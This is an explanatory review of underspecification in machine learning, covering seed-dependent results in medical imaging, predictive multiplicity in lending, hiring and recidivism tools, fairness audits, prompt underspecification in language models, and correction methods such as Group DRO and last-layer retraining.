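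That reading depends on how visible the disease was in the patients, which DeGrave and colleagues' comparison of internal and external performance does not measure. Performance can also drop at a new hospital without any fault in the model, for example because the cases there are milder. The design of *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) separates some of these possibilities. The benchmark trains models on one British dataset, then tests them on images from a hospital in Leeds and on a Spanish dataset. For some of the Leeds patients, it also changes the definition of a positive case, for example by counting other kinds of pneumonia as positive. A detector that responds to pneumonia in general should do better under that definition.

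These were research models. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* (2023) cites a systematic review which concluded, without relying on the idea of underspecification, that the published COVID-19 detectors for X-rays and CT scans had no potential clinical use because of methodological flaws and biases.

### External validation of products on the market

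Evidence about products is scarcer than evidence about research models. *The Path to Validating AI Screening Systems* (Lu, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022) summarises a validation study of seven commercially available screening algorithms for diabetic retinopathy, the disease in the ten-model experiment. Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that an algorithm catches, ranged from 50.98% to 85.90%, and specificity from 60.42% to 83.69%. Among 1,000 people with the disease, the least sensitive algorithm would miss about 490 and the most sensitive about 140. The article compares these results with a standard of 82.22% sensitivity and 84.36% specificity, and only one algorithm came near both figures.

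Validations of a single product have often looked better. The same article, on Retina Today's website, mentions one algorithm with 100% sensitivity and 82% specificity among 2,680 patients in Valencia, and another with 92.25% sensitivity and 89.04% specificity on 4,504 images from Zambia. According to the article, such studies are hard to interpret, and testing several algorithms on the same patients allows a direct comparison. High sensitivity alone can mean very little. In another evaluation, one algorithm labelled every case as diseased or ungradable, which gave it 100% sensitivity and a 100% false-positive rate.

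The 35-point spread between products can't be attributed to underspecification, because the developers used different data, networks and alarm thresholds. A lower threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The comparison does show that products sold for the same purpose can behave very differently on the same patients, which a buyer could not have learned from each company's internal validation.

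### How much evidence does a claim of superiority need?

Researchers in medical imaging usually report that a new method beats an old one on a held-out test. If the score depends on the random seed, a method may win because of a lucky run. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) estimates how much this matters. It builds on an earlier analysis of published papers. In 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers, that analysis found a probability above 5% that the claimed winner was really no better. It accounted only for the limited number of test images.

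In segmentation, a model outlines an organ or tumour, and the Dice score measures how well its outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 to 1. For two methods A and B with n test cases, the squared standard error of the difference in mean score is

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the scores across cases and r is the correlation between the two methods' scores. The last two terms are new. Each δ is the standard deviation of a method's average score across seeds. The first term shrinks as the test set grows, but the new terms do not.

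Sanchez and colleagues set both δ to 0.01, or one point, a typical value in studies that had trained the same medical model repeatedly. They take s as 0.197 and r as 0.67. With these values, the formula gives the smallest difference in Dice score that keeps the probability of a false claim below 5%:

| Test cases | Seed variation ignored | Seed variation of one point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
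| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |

A method that leads by one point after a single training run would still have about a 24% chance of being no better, even with an unlimited test set. Sanchez and colleagues simulate the same problem for classification and find that with fewer than 300 test cases, a six-point lead in accuracy is not enough to show that one method is better.

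Seed variation belongs in the calculation only for the claim that one method is better than another, which is what most papers assert. A hospital choosing between two finished models needs to know which is better, so the seeds that produced them no longer matter. More training runs reduce the terms for seed variation. With five seeds for each method and a very large test set, a lead of about one point would be enough to support the claim that one method is better.

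The value of one point is probably too high, because it includes some of the test-set noise that Jordan's method removes. One of the studies that Sanchez and colleagues draw on found a standard deviation of about 0.01 for brain tumours, with 97 test cases. If two runs of one method disagreed case by case as much as two different methods do in the formula, test-set noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.011 on 97 cases. Two runs probably agree more than that, so noise may explain only part of the 0.01. The formula already has a term for test-set size, so it counts that part twice. Sanchez and colleagues expect seed variation to be smaller on larger test sets, and call for a large experiment to measure it.

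Other measurements in their survey range from 0.002 to 0.024. Averaging several models into an ensemble reduced the variation, for example from 0.024 to 0.005 for a model that detects cancer in lymph nodes.

Sanchez and colleagues suspect that claims about subgroups, such as patients of one sex or from one hospital, are even less reliable. The retinal experiment offers some support, since the ten models agreed more closely on the whole test set than on images from the new camera. Their suspicion will be hard to check with test sets of the usual size. For a subgroup of 50 patients, the same formula requires a lead of about 4.5 points, 3.8 of which would be needed even if every seed gave the same model.

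## What are the consequences for people affected by deployed models?

The medical retraining experiments used research pipelines, so no patient's treatment depended on the results. In lending, hiring and criminal justice, predictive models already influence decisions about people. The abstract of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* claims that underspecification can lead to instability and poor behaviour in practice. An argument from the retraining experiments to harm needs four premises, and each requires its own evidence:

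1. Many near-optimal predictors exist. Retraining the pipeline, or searching its class of models, has to produce several predictors with practically the same held-out performance.
2. These predictors differ in behaviour that matters to somebody. A stress test or a comparison of individual predictions has to show differences larger than sampling noise.
3. The pipeline cannot tell them apart. This premise covers everything a developer checks before release, so the evidence has to come from the real release process and not only from a held-out test.
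4. Deployment exposes the difference. The inputs on which the predictors disagree have to occur in use, and the output has to change what happens to someone.

The retraining experiments support the first two premises for many research pipelines. Evidence for the third is scarce because outsiders seldom see what a company checks before releasing a model. Testing the fourth requires data from deployed models. That premise can hold without a distribution shift, since equally accurate predictors can disagree about people who resemble those in the training data.

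### Arbitrary decisions about individuals

If two equally accurate predictors disagree about a loan applicant, the result depends on which one the lender happened to deploy. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures of this problem. They start from a baseline classifier h₀ and consider all competing classifiers h in the same class whose training error is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of people who get a different prediction from at least one competing classifier:

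α = (1/n) × Σ max over h of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competing classifier replaced the baseline:

δ = max over h of (1/n) × Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

Suppose a lender has ten past applicants and four models that predict whether each one will repay. Applicants 1 to 5 repaid and the others did not.

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
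|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Model A | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Model B | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Model C | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Every model makes two errors and approves five people. Replacing the baseline with model A changes four of the ten predictions, and neither of the other models changes more than two, so discrepancy is 40%. For each of applicants 3 to 8, at least one competing model gives a different answer from the baseline, so ambiguity is 60%. The other four applicants get the same answer from every model.

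Two classifiers can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. That sum is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, which is 40% in the example. The limit is higher when the outcome is harder to predict, so more people can receive conflicting predictions.

Marx and colleagues applied the measures to eight data sets about people in the American criminal justice system. The best known comes from the news organisation ProPublica and concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The researchers fitted their own linear classifiers to predict rearrest and did not test COMPAS itself. Their best classifier had an error rate of 33.4% on test data. With a tolerance of one percentage point, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. For one defendant, a competing classifier with the same training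 and test error as the baseline gave the opposite prediction.

Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight data sets. It could also differ between groups. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

These figures also cover classifiers that no ordinary pipeline would return, as a Rashomon set does. To compute ambiguity, Marx and colleagues searched separately for each person for the most accurate classifier that would reverse that person's prediction. When they instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on the weights, ambiguity in the rearrest data fell from 44% to 10% and discrepancy from 17% to 7%.

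Retraining with a new seed is an even narrower test. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of fairness audits, reports that retraining a neural network once changed 3.6% of the decisions in a set of American mortgage data, and between 3.4% and 8.0% in three other data sets. It also reports that running a single trained network under different numerical settings changed up to 860 decisions per data set. The 3.6% is much smaller than 44%, but it comes from one new seed, and further seeds would increase the number of people whose decision changes at least once.

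Both measures in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* apply to yes-or-no predictions, but many tools produce a risk score. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends them to scores by treating two estimates as conflicting when they differ by at least a chosen amount. The right amount depends on the decision, because a difference that is harmless in a clinic might matter in a parole hearing.

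More recent evidence on criminal justice is less alarming. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a released prisoner will return to prison. Singh and Castillo used records of 17,542 releases to build 78 alternative scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models chosen at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%.

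This level of agreement is well above the theoretical minimum. If each of 78 models erred on 35% of people, about the error rate of Singh and Castillo's ordinary scoring models, and the errors were spread as evenly as possible, two models would agree on only about 54% of people. In practice the models made many of the same errors, although they gave very different weights to individual features. They disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements increased agreement. One requirement was that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a score, which excluded some models that earlier studies would have counted.

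One proposal is to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, because doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the ordinary scoring models, this reduced the false-positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% and raised the false-negative rate from 17.0% to 31.1%. In the test year, about 200 fewer people would be wrongly classed as likely to return to prison, and about 75 more people who did return would be classed as unlikely to. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, hardly changed (from 70.0% to 70.6%). Much of the effect therefore resembles that of raising the threshold for "high risk", though the policy also guarantees that no other model in the set would have given the person a lower score.

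Whether an arbitrary prediction does lasting harm also depends on whether the person can try again elsewhere. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model uses the results to decide whether to recommend them. On average, it does not recommend 41.8% of the applications for a position, and employers are unlikely to consider those further. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, which is more than chance would produce. Some of the models served several companies, so an applicant rejected by a model at one company was guaranteed the same result at any other company using that model.

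The models differed in whom they rejected. Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model and found that each applicant would have received at least one recommendation. But when they simulated applicants applying more widely than they really had, each applicant needed 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. An applicant rejected by one model may thus be recommended by another, but loses that chance if employers share a model. The data do not show which rejections were arbitrary, since some applicants may have suited few of the jobs.

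Language models add another source of arbitrariness. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, found that the four models it tested picked the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. The best cutoff on a 100-point suitability scale ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so a candidate who scored 60 could be accepted with one model and rejected with another. Neither result measures underspecification, because the order effect is a defect within each model and the cutoffs compare models from different pipelines.

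### When a person makes the final decision

A conflicting score harms an applicant only if it changes the outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores changed decisions at a selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. One model was trained on a single year of past applications and a second on that year and the year before. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 86.9 and 87.8 out of 100 on one validation set, but on a scale from 1 to 10 they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

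When the two scores differed, showing officers the higher one raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely insensitive to which model they saw. But the data are also compatible with a true effect of up to about 1.1 points, which would raise these applicants' chances by roughly a quarter, since only about 4% got in when officers saw the lower score. Nearly half of the differences were a single point on the scale, although larger gaps did not produce a consistent effect either.

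The university used the score as one input among many and rejected nobody on the score alone. In screening by pymetrics, however, a low score usually ends the application. In a study of felony sentencing in Virginia that Lee and colleagues cite, higher risk scores led to longer sentences. Premise 4 therefore has to be checked separately for each way of using a model.

### Disparities between groups

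Even if few decisions change, the changes may fall unevenly across groups. Researchers often measure unequal treatment by average odds, the mean of the gaps between groups in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. Suppose a model identifies 80% of high-earning men but 70% of high-earning women, and wrongly labels 20% of other men and 14% of other women as high earners. The gaps are 10 and 6 points, so their average is 8 points.

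Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network 50 times to predict income from census data. Average odds, a measure of the gap in error rates between groups, varied widely between runs, while overall performance varied much less. Methods designed to reduce bias did not remove the variation. Almost all of it came from the order of the training examples, and the initial weights had little influence. Within a single run, this gap also changed substantially from one pass through the data to the next, so stopping slightly earlier could produce a model with a different gap.

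Ganesh and colleagues trace changes in the fairness gap between groups to those with few training examples, whose predictions change more easily with the latest updates to the weights. They could widen or narrow the gap by choosing the order of the training data for one final pass, with little effect on accuracy. A developer could use this method to make a model fairer, or to make an unfair model pass an audit.

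Some of the variation in results for small groups could be sampling noise. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) checks for this with six speech-recognition models that differ only in their seed. For Black speakers, results varied 2.7 times as much between runs as the uncertainty interval from a single run would suggest, which is good evidence that the models really differ. Black speakers were still the worst-served group at every level of audio compression in the study, so the seed affected how large their disadvantage was more than whether they had one.

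Changing the seed does not always change an audit's conclusion. In *Same Model, Different People*, a new seed changed 6 of 60 fairness verdicts, all of them results of statistical tests. None of the changes turned a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass.

Disparities can also vary between models that a vendor builds by the same method for different jobs. American regulators look more closely at a hiring procedure if a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all pymetrics applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately and corrected for the number of tests, 10.6% of positions met both conditions for Black applicants. A model may learn from as few as 50 current employees, so chance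 in training may contribute to these differences. The choice of employees and the mix of applicants may also contribute, and separating these causes would require retraining the models.

### Model updates and unspecified instructions

When a company retrains or replaces a model, people can receive different treatment even though the new model scores as well as the old one. The two admissions models are a mild example, since adding one earlier year of data changed most applicants' scores. Users of language models face this problem more often, because providers update these models frequently and do not always announce what changed.

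*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied underspecification that arises after training, from a developer's instructions rather than from the training data and held-out test as in the earlier cases. A developer who builds a travel adviser on a language model writes a prompt, a set of standing instructions, which may specify the tone but not whether to mention visas. Several behaviours then satisfy the prompt, and the model's defaults determine which one users get.

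The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task, then measured how often the outputs satisfied the stated and unstated requirements. On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. Still, in 41.1% of cases the models satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so a developer who tested only the current version might see no need to state it.

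Updates could remove this accidental compliance. Across three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20 points after an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, outputs from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May version. The models also followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew, so stating every requirement is not a simple solution.

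These results support the third premise, since a developer who checks only the stated requirements will not notice the change. They do not show that the seed matters, because the model providers changed much more than the seed between versions, and *What Prompts Don't Say* does not hold an overall score constant. Many of the requirements also concern style, where a lapse is annoying but not harmful.

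Sampling repeatedly from one model may not reveal that a task is underspecified. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) gave three language models programming tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. One task asked for the largest value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. The models consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number.

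Such consistent misreadings affected over 10% of the original tasks in one benchmark and over half of the deliberately underspecified versions. Richter and Papadakis's formula requires 59 identical answers for 95% confidence that the model would answer differently less than 5% of the time. Even then, the identical answers show only that the model is consistent, and its reading may be wrong.

### Would an identically trained model have failed too?

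To attribute a failure to underspecification in the narrow sense, researchers have to show that another run of the same pipeline could have avoided it. They can test this by following the retraining protocol and running the new copies on the inputs that caused the failure. If ten copies all fail, the share of runs that would avoid the failure is probably below about 26%, and a cause that affects every copy, such as structural conflict, a distribution shift or a plain error, is more likely.

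Reports of problems with deployed systems seldom test whether retraining on the same data would reproduce the failure. In one of the better-documented cases, an external audit found that RisCanvi, a tool for predicting reoffending, missed many people who went on to reoffend and had unequal false-positive rates for Spanish nationals and foreigners. Singh and Castillo measured a false-negative rate of 84.3% among people released in 2019. RisCanvi uses logistic regression, which normally has a single best solution for given data, so retraining it on the same data would very likely reproduce the failure. Its training set was also small, about a seventeenth the size of Singh and Castillo's. Their own models gave errors on both outcomes equal weight, which by itself leads to more high-risk predictions, so comparing them with RisCanvi does not show whether its data or its threshold was the main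 fault. Either would be an ordinary modelling problem, not underspecification.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems for students, repeated a fairness correction with 20 seeds. Every run altered 706 predictions, all of them for international students. This happened because the correction is designed to treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, and a group's size does not depend on the seed. However, the study reran only the correction and a simple substitute model, not the vendor's own predictor.

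In other cases, the cause is unconfirmed. Bommasani and colleagues could rerun pymetrics's finished models on new combinations of applicants and jobs, but they did not retrain any. Yang and colleagues mention an existing travel adviser that did not state what some activities required in advance, which caused chaos for travellers. They present it as an example of missing instructions, but confirming that would require showing that a fuller prompt or another model version fixes the problem. There is also no retraining test for the melanoma network that responded to surgical ink.

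So no one has retrained the deployed predictor in any of these cases to see whether a copy would have failed in the same way. An outside investigator usually can't, because retraining requires the original data, code and settings. The developer has all of these, and ten more training runs of a small model would take little compute.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

The people whom models affect can also benefit when there are many near-optimal predictors. Black, Raghavan and Barocas argued in 2022 that if equally accurate models differ in how they treat groups, a developer may be able to choose a fairer one without losing accuracy. A company could then no longer defend a disparity just by citing its model's accuracy.

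Singh and Castillo tested the idea on the Catalan data. They searched the models within one percentage point of their best solution for the one with the smallest gap in error rates. On the 2019 releases, its largest gap between any two groups was about 5 points, compared with a gap of 11.4 points in false-positive rates for their boosted-tree model, a more complex method that auditors had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi. But much of the improvement came from using simple scoring models instead of boosted trees. Even without a search for fairness, the scoring models had average gaps of 2.5 points in false positives and 5.9 in false negatives on the same people.

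A developer who does not look for a fairer model may miss one. Singh and Castillo, citing *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), write that a model drawn at random from the near-optimal set can be much more discriminatory than the best one. Comparing models' predictions is not always enough to identify the fairer one. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for everyone in the data, although one relied on gender and the other on income and tax history.

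The fairest of many training runs may look fairest only by chance, just as the most accurate seed may look most accurate by chance, so the developer has to check the chosen model on data not used to choose it. A fairness criterion also does not determine which individuals benefit or are harmed. After Marx and colleagues selected classifiers that minimised the accuracy gap between African-American and other defendants, 102 competing classifiers remained.

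In American employment law, a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. The employer may defend the practice as necessary for the job, but the claimant can still win by identifying an effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Multiplicity makes it more likely that an alternative exists, but a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the pipeline needed to find it. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that companies should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find one. The federal statute does not state this duty explicitly. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this form of liability. The order could not repeal the statute, so private claims remain possible.

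Claimants face a similar obstacle under EU law. Singh and Castillo point out that the person alleging discrimination has to produce the first evidence of it, usually without access to the scoring rule. The EU's AI Act classes recidivism prediction as high-risk and will require such systems to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and resilience to inconsistencies. A developer could report ambiguity or the results of retraining as evidence of consistency, but doing so would not oblige the developer to adopt the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models.

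## What makes a pipeline choose the intended predictor?

A developer may want a predictor that is fairer or does not rely on the background, but an underspecified pipeline scores it no higher than the alternatives. More data of the same kind cannot separate these predictors, so the developer has to add information from another source. The remedies differ mainly in what information they add and how hard it is to obtain.

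### Group labels

The most direct addition is a label for each training example that records its group, such as "waterbird on land". Sagawa and colleagues use these labels in group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). Instead of the average loss, this method minimises the loss of the worst group:

min over f of max over g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | group g].

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it multiplies each weight by an exponential of that group's loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network on the weighted loss. If one group's loss stays 1 above another's and the step size for the weights is 0.1, the ratio of their weights grows by about 10% a step and reaches twenty to one after 30 steps.

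Group DRO's objective, the largest group loss, still does not rule out memorisation. Once a large network has memorised the 56 waterbirds on land, its training loss is close to zero in every group, so the objective is close to zero too. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine Group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights, or stop training early. On CelebA, Group DRO with the usual weak penalty reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group, the same as standard training. With a strong penalty it reached 86.7%. Because small groups generalise worse, Sagawa and colleagues also add a term C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. On Waterbirds this term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

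*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* also uses the same labels to constrain the network's internal representation. The method, SCER, averages the representations of each group. The difference between the averages for one class on two backgrounds gives a spurious direction, and the difference between the averages for two classes on one background gives a core direction. A penalty increases as the last layer uses the spurious direction more and decreases as it uses the core direction more. Under the paper's assumptions, the worst-group error is typically Φ((s − c)/2), where s and c measure the classifier's use of the spurious and core directions and Φ is the normal distribution function. With c = 3, reducing s from 1 to 0 lowers the error from 16% to 7%.

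Group labels help only with the groups they describe. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any population with at least two groups contains one for which, if Group DRO omits it, either standard training already solves the incomplete problem or some solution to that problem does worse than standard training on the omitted group. The proof shows only that such a group exists, and their experiments were more encouraging. When they gave Group DRO the labels for one identity category at a time in CivilComments, it scored between 62.9% and 66.7% on the worst of all the groups, compared with 48.0% for standard training.

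### A small balanced set

Last-layer retraining needs far fewer group labels. In Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the standard way, freeze everything except its last layer, and refit that layer on a small set in which all groups are the same size. According to Delzer and Bender, DFR matched methods such as Group DRO with a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set.

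The earlier two-feature example shows why this works. On a balanced set, the margins w₁ + 2w₂ and w₁ − 2w₂ occur equally often. The logistic loss is convex, so its average over these two margins is never lower than its value at their midpoint, w₁. The best spurious weight w₂ is therefore zero for any core weight w₁. Only the data for the last step have changed, and the features are the same ones that produced the background rule early in training.

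The success of DFR is good evidence that the networks had already encoded the core feature and that standard training gave it too little weight in the last layer. It is weaker evidence that the networks learned the feature from the skewed data, because they may have learned it during pre-training on ImageNet. If the representation lacks the core feature, retraining the last layer cannot recover it.

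### Inferred groups

Group labels are expensive to collect, and often nobody has recorded the spurious feature. *Just Train Twice* (2021), or JTT, infers the groups instead. It trains a network briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data in which those examples appear many times. The method assumes that the first network has learned little besides the shortcut, so that its errors are mostly examples from minority groups.

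The assumption holds only for part of training. In the two-feature example, the errors are exactly the minority from step 1 to about step 220, and then there are no errors. Someone has to choose when to stop, and in the published version of JTT that choice was based on worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues reran JTT without group labels, tuning it on worst-class accuracy instead. The table gives worst-group accuracies. GRACE is a registry of patients admitted to hospital with acute coronary syndrome.

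| Benchmark | Standard training | JTT, tuned with group labels | JTT, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 86.7% | 71.2% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 81.1% | 48.3% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 69.3% | 51.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 72.6% | 65.1% |
| GRACE | 93.3% | 90.2% | 67.2% |

Without group labels, JTT was worse than standard training on four of the five. For the first four benchmarks, the figures with labels come from earlier publications, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap. On GRACE, however, the same researchers ran both versions, and the version with labels scored 23 points higher. On MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records, the labels made no difference.

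Newer methods try to avoid the stopping problem by using a network that has finished training. Kumar (2026, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*) blurs each training image and checks whether the predicted class changes. He reasons that the network classifies majority images by a shared rule but has memorised minority images individually, so its predictions for the minority images are fragile. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

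Kumar then splits each class into images whose prediction changed and those whose prediction did not, and retrains with equal weight on each part. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. The inferred labels therefore gave about four-fifths of the possible gain, although only 169 of the 462 flagged images belonged to a minority group. Imperfect detection was enough because the minority started with so little weight. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the waterbird images, and they would receive about 26% of the weight in their class with the inferred groups and 50% with the true ones.

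Kumar describes this as a single observation from one data set and one seed, with no matched comparison with rival methods. The explanation is also uncertain. Blur removes fine detail but keeps coarse structure and colour, so it may hide the bird and leave the background visible. A network that recognises a waterbird on land by its beak would then rely on the background and change its answer, even if it had memorised nothing. If so, the method would work for broad backgrounds but fail for a small watermark, which blur would also remove.

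Li and colleagues look for minority examples in the network's representation. An example that lies closer to the average of another class than to that of its own class goes into the minority. The method then learns a transformation that moves both parts of a class towards a common centre, and refits the classifier. In their simple data model, the split is exactly right if

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1,

where ρ is the majority's share and B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core feature. With ρ at 95%, B has to exceed about 1.05, and with ρ at 75%, about 1.41. This is essentially the condition under which the spurious feature dominates early training in Fazla and Hashemi's theorem, if strength means squared size. The method should therefore find the groups in roughly the cases where standard training would learn the shortcut first.

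It still assumes that the dominant feature is the unwanted one, which the data cannot confirm. Li and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that treat the simpler feature as spurious. On images of coloured digits, such a method helps when the task is to read the digit but does harm when the task is to name the colour.

Gourabathina and colleagues' method, MARLA, gives more weight to examples for which a trained network assigns a low probability to the correct label. It finds the few directions in the representation along which these examples vary most, and corrects the network's output only along those directions. Without group labels, its worst-group score was 90.1% on Waterbirds, 82.8% on CelebA and 75.3% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays on which standard training scored 41.7%. The method assumes that the failures appear in the data used for the correction and are concentrated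 in a few directions.

Tuning without group labels can still use group information. The standard Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, so worst-class accuracy on it already reflects performance on mismatched backgrounds.

### Unlabelled data from the deployment setting

None of these methods can help if the minority groups are empty, as in version (a) of the cow example. *Diversify and Disambiguate* assumes that the developer also has unlabelled inputs from the setting where the model will work. It attaches several output layers, or heads, to one network. Every head has to fit the labelled training data, and a penalty on the unlabelled data pushes their predictions to be independent. The penalty is the mutual information between two heads' predictions A and B:

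I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))].

Suppose the unlabelled photographs show cows and camels on random backgrounds. If both heads follow the background, they always agree, and their mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. If one follows the animal and the other the background, their answers are independent and the mutual information is zero. If one head answers "cow" and the other "camel" whenever the animal and background disagree, it is about 0.08. The penalty is therefore lowest when one head follows the animal and the other the background.

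The penalty does not show which head is right, so the developer labels a few photographs on which the heads disagree. A single correctly labelled photograph of a cow on sand rules out the background rule.

The unlabelled data must contain the missing combinations, and the heads may instead disagree about some irrelevant feature. The method also depends on underspecification. In version (c), the animal rule makes twice as many errors on the labelled data as the background rule, so requiring every head to fit those data penalises the intended animal rule.

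### Domain knowledge

A developer who knows something about the task can build that knowledge into the pipeline. The architecture can exclude a shortcut, as a convolutional network would have excluded the location of the stars and moons. A constraint can fix the direction of an effect, like the rule that progress in rehabilitation never raises a risk score. The developer can also delete an input, as D'Amour and colleagues did with the timestamp in the kidney model.

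Deleting a feature is harder when it is spread over an image. P-ClArC, one of the methods that Delzer and Bender test, does it inside the network. From examples with and without the unwanted feature, it estimates a direction v of length 1 in one layer's representation. It then replaces each representation x by

x − v vᵀ(x − z),

where z is the average of examples without the feature. Every input now has the same value along v, so later layers cannot use it. If the core feature is not perpendicular to v, the projection removes part of it too. At an angle of 30 degrees, half of its strength is lost.

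RR-ClArC uses the same direction but adds a penalty to the loss whenever a small movement along v would change the output. In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), a generative model alters each training image just enough to change the network's prediction, and an expert judges whether the true class has changed as well. If a watermark has become bolder but the face is still not smiling, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. Because the expert labels combinations missing from the data, CFKD can work even when a minority group has no training examples.

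A developer can use domain knowledge more simply by training several predictors and keeping the one that does best on a stress test of the required behaviour. But the chosen predictor can be no better than the best one the pipeline returns. On pixelated images, even the best of the 50 ResNet-50 networks would typically score less than half the BiT models' average. On the passive sentences in HANS, all 100 runs failed, so selection could not have helped. A stress test used for selection also becomes part of the pipeline, so the developer needs a new test to check the chosen predictor.

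### Five methods on small data sets

Most published comparisons use thousands of training images and hundreds of minority examples. Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods under conditions closer to those of a medical project. They used five tasks:

- Squares: judge whether a small square is dark or bright. The spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: recognise a smile in CelebA. The spurious feature is the opacity of an added watermark.
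- Blond: recognise blond hair in CelebA. The spurious feature is gender.
- Camelyon17: detect tumours in tissue images. The spurious feature is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles: judge the maturity of ovarian follicles. The spurious feature is their size.

For each of the first four, they drew two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, it matches in 98% of images of one class and half the images of the other. Each minority group has eight training and two validation images. Follicles is a real collection of 1,507 images, which they used unchanged.

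For each data set, one ResNet-18 was trained from random weights, and every method was applied to that same network. The table gives the mean of the four group accuracies, followed by the worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. All methods except CFKD had the true group labels.

| Data set | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
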